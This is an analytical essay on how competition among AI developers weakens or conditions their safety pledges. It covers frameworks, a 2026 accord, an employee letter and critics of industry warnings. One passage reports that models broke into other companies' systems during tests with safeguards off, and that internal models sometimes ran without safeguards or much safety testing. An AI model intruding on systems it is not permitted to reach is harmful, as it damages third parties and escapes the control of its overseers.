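OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit research group. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

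OpenAI isn't known to have applied this clause to any rival. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival has good values and how close it is to AGI. It is also hard to tell when the clause applies if developers are level. If the best model typically leads for about seven weeks, nobody can say with confidence which company would reach AGI first.

Seven years later, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards in response to a rival's release. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" abilities, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce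 the change publicly and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument for this clause depends on how well the rival's model can replace OpenAI's. Suppose 100 people would use an unprotected OpenAI model to carry out an attack. If no other model could help them, OpenAI's safeguards could stop all 100. If a rival's unprotected model is just as useful, they will use it instead, and OpenAI's safeguards stop nobody. If the rival's model is weaker and only 30 of them could succeed with it, OpenAI's safeguards still stop the other 70.

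A clause like this could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If three companies have safeguards rated 90 out of 100 and a fourth releases a model with safeguards rated 40, the first three could lower theirs to just above 40 and still be more careful than the fourth. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

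Open-weight models with strong cyber abilities, such as GLM-5.3, may already have come close to triggering the clause, since users can remove their safeguards. OpenAI hasn't announced a reduction on these grounds, and it restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities even though such models were available. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*).

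Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research group, made its commitments depend more generally on what other companies do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer uses them. It called these safeguards recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. No single event triggers this clause, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had used it.

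### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause the training or release of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. This promise had an exception, though people often treated it as unconditional. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

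Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went further. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A careful rival that is close behind is now enough to release Anthropic from the pledge, whereas the old footnote allowed it to relax its safeguards only if a rival was reckless.

| Policy | What competitors would have to do | What the developer could then do |
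|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and help |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Reduce its safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards and press for regulation |
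| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Stay close behind Anthropic | Continue without the pause it once promised |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Leave out some of its own |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors rushed ahead. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because a senior manager cited competitors as the reason for a documented policy change. It doesn't show that Anthropic took less care with any particular model, and the company restricted Mythos and delayed training another model after the new policy took effect.

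The lead condition probably means the pledge will rarely apply. Leads between released models are short, so a company that checks whether it is far enough ahead to pause will usually find a rival close behind. Unreleased models might give it a longer lead, but only the company would know about it.

A monopolist would not need any of these clauses, so they show that developers expect rivals to affect how careful they can be. The reason isn't always commercial. OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue that a safeguard does less good when a dangerous model is available elsewhere, which could be true even if neither company cared about profit. Kaplan's explanation fits both commercial and safety motives, since a developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals and may do little to slow AI overall.

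### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to several competitors at once. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that these include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

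The companies face no penalties if they break the Accord. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Since the main US developers all signed, a developer that pays for thorough audits should lose less ground to the others than if it acted alone. But a company would still save money by doing the minimum, and no Chinese developer signed. The Accord also doesn't cover how fast companies may develop AI or what they should do if a rival that hasn't signed releases something dangerous.

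The government that sponsored the Accord also encourages the race. A week before the signing, Mills quoted Trump as writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeating that he wouldn't slow AI down. Trump and others argue that companies will make AI safe because they could face civil or criminal liability if they don't. Liability should work better for harms that a court can trace to one company than for a catastrophe that leaves no company able to pay.

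### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also discusses slowing down in its prospectus. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, concludes that Anthropic won't pace development on its own. It will give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, but it thinks any limit on speed has to apply to the whole industry. He also says Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

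If that reading is right, Anthropic tells investors that it must automate AI research to compete, while its chief executive asks governments to slow the same development. The race models show that these positions can be consistent, but a developer that plans to race also gives its rivals a reason to continue.

Anthropic concedes in its IPO prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* that Anthropic, in an earlier draft, said safety work takes a lot of resources and has an unclear return, while new models drive customers' use of its services. Dagens PS also quoted Anthropic as saying that the market would reward trustworthy and safe AI.

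Ordinary shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic go faster. The cover of its prospectus describes a structure in which the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reported that Anthropic warns investors that its founders' decisions may conflict with the company's "short-, medium-, or long-term" financial interests.

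These arrangements protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders better than from its customers, because a company has to pay for chips even if its founder holds a majority of the votes. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and many customers can stop spending whenever they like.

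The structure also relies on the founders' judgment. The Los Angeles Times column compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's early motto, "Don't be evil", which it says gave way to commercial interests. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It is therefore unclear who would prevail if the trustees wanted to stop a release and the founders didn't.

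### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

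In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer stopped. Max Tegmark, who organised it, later said that many company leaders he spoke to privately wanted a pause but felt trapped. By 2026, some of those leaders were willing to say something similar in a public statement. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories of that later statement.

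A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on 28 July has 1,134 names and entries, of which 267, or 24%, are anonymous. Anthropic's employees account for 47% of the total. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of how many employees had signed at each company that evening:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
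| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough because the employee numbers come from LinkedIn, and some of Google's signatories may work outside DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, more than 1,000 people at OpenAI would have signed. Anthropic's staff may have signed at a higher rate because the company attracts people who care about safety, or because signing was easier when their chief executive had done so.

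The 96% who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Some may not have seen it, and others may have thought it went too far or not far enough. Because the signatories chose to sign, we can't infer from their number how common their views are among AI developers' staff.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so it isn't testimony against them either. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. The letter would have been more revealing if staff had signed it against their employers' wishes. The anonymous signatures suggest that some people still expected signing to harm them, though others may have wanted only privacy.

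Some of the 70 public comments are more specific about competition than the letter. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote that AI companies seemed "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen the pace of AI pressure companies to cut corners on safety, although he didn't think progress was dangerous yet. Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, described safety as getting brief attention before everyone returns to the race. She wanted companies to move more of their effort to safety research rather than do less research.

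None of these insiders named a test that a company had shortened or a safety project that had lost its chips. They may know of examples but be unable to share them because of confidentiality. Their comments are good evidence that some staff feel the pressure, but weak evidence of how much safety work it has displaced.

The signatories also disagreed about where the pressure comes from. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that US companies could coordinate fairly easily and that rivalry with China was the greater danger. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit" conflicted because he opposes regulation that established companies shape for their own benefit.

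### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's dangers more acute (quoted in Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access to models as Anthropic's employees to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* (Hindustan Times).

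Amodei also wanted the US to regulate all its leading developers, and the companies to cooperate voluntarily under a legal waiver until it did. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals that limit what they sell, because these usually leave customers with less choice and higher prices. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like such an agreement, even if both made it for safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of Amodei's request within hours.

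Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it called its most powerful model yet. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said it wanted to slow the development of models that could fully automate AI research, not existing models. It expected developers to be able to train such models soon and thought current safeguards would be inadequate for them. On that account, the release did not directly contradict the essay, but Opus 5.5 also helped Anthropic pay for the research that leads to those models.

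In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's dangers depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He counted among these choices whether developers are willing, or required by law, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". This makes the companies partly responsible. If careful training and testing can reduce the danger, competition explains why a company might do less of them, but it doesn't excuse the company.

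### Fears inside the companies

Some insiders have gone further than asking for coordination. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned on 8 September and wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested. Giving up that money suggests he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

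Daniel Kokotajlo has given talks to staff at AI companies since he left OpenAI. He told Mills that the staff keep debating among themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". Kokotajlo thinks that researchers who scale up AI are doing something wrong, so he may notice their doubts more readily than their confidence.

In November, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Some thought executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were, while others believed researchers could solve the problems.

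More than two dozen sources is a lot for an article like this, and a reporter can check whether their accounts agree. But readers don't know who the sources are, how many work at each company or whether some come from outside the companies. Mills also heard only from people willing to talk, and worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist than satisfied ones.

The sources' fear was also about future decisions. The article gives no case of executives releasing, for the sake of profit, a model that staff considered unsafe. Anthropic replied by pointing to the delay in training a recent model and said that its responsibility covers the models it uses internally as well as those it releases. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Both companies named something they had done, but neither said what it would give up if a rival moved ahead.

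Some companies were considering keeping their best models for internal use only. Competition would then be harder to see, since nobody outside a company would know how strong its best model was.

Researchers at the think tank GovAI worry about this kind of hidden use. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Gioino reported that GovAI's Alan Chan said internal models had sometimes run without safeguards and without much safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. Turning safeguards off can be justified, because testers sometimes need to find out what a model can do without restrictions. Chan didn't say that competition was the cause, but his account suggests that a published test may not describe how a company uses the model internally.

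### Reasons not to slow down

Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer does more good by competing than by staying out. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) explained the company's position that it has to build advanced models to lead on safety. Researchers can't study how a powerful model deceives people without having one. A successful developer can also show that safeguards are affordable, which puts pressure on rivals to adopt them.

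There is some evidence that AI developers copy each other's safety standards. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework the following May. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. But the companies may have been responding to governments or to the same research rather than to Anthropic. Competitors can also copy weaker standards. After OpenAI offered customers a service that didn't retain their data, Anthropic dropped its own data retention rule.

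ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested the industry didn't need to slow down together, citing Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. If companies can delay a model when they find a problem, a common limit would also hold back models without problems. But Meta's delay, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't show that a company would let a rival overtake it.

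Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. Huang had criticised Amodei in June 2025 for seeming to believe that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want to do it safely. Openness lets outsiders find faults that a company's own staff might miss, but it also helps criminals. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so it would lose a great deal of business if they all slowed down.

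Axios noted the fear that Chinese developers would take the lead if US companies slowed alone, and estimated that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. Both are arguments against a slowdown, and both support the signatories' claim that a company or country that slowed alone would be under pressure to speed up again.

### Who gains from the warnings

Critics say AI companies talk about danger and competition because it is good for business. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as frighteningly powerful. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter, pointed out that Anthropic confidentially filed the first papers for its stock market listing on 1 June and published its case for keeping the option to slow or pause AI three days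 later. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, thought some of the September warnings might be publicity before the companies' listings, according to Dagens PS.

But warnings also carry financial risks for the companies. Dagens PS reported that AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei's essay, and commentators discussed whether Anthropic would have to postpone its listing. An executive who only wanted a high share price could have chosen a better time. Amodei had also been warning about AI's dangers for years, including when Anthropic had much less to sell.

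A more serious objection is that pacing could protect the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush start-ups, and that Anthropic also has much to gain from limits on open-weight models. Max von Thun, a competition policy researcher, has similarly argued that safety warnings serve established companies. Karpf accepts that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

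Anthropic's earlier proposals partly answer this charge. The company suggested rules only for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt. But a joint limit on speed would help the current leader stay ahead if every large developer had to advance at the same pace.

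The American Conservative also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It says METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income or access has a reason not to offend it, though these ties don't show that any evaluation was wrong.

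Self-interest can lead a company to describe competition differently to different audiences. When Anthropic or OpenAI asks for common rules, it benefits from describing competition as overwhelming, because that explains why it hasn't already slowed down. When either sells a product to a bank, it has reason to say that competition hasn't affected safety at all. In a prospectus, a company has a legal reason to list every danger. John Coffee, a securities lawyer quoted by Hindustan Times, said such disclosures limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. But the company also wants investors to believe that safety won't cost them much. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

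Executives can also present a decision as a sacrifice when it requires them to give up little. In September, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because events in AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times noted that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

Employees have mixed incentives too. Many own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about shortcuts. Those who fear for their reputation may prefer to blame competition, which nobody at the company controls, rather than a manager or their own work. Former employees can speak more freely, but they may be angry, and their knowledge soon goes out of date.

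Insiders' accounts deserve the most weight when they contain an admission that reflects badly on the speaker or the company and can be checked against a record. Kaplan's explanation for weakening the pause pledge qualifies, because anyone can compare the two versions of the policy. Turley's reported "code orange" message at OpenAI might also qualify if the company published the text.
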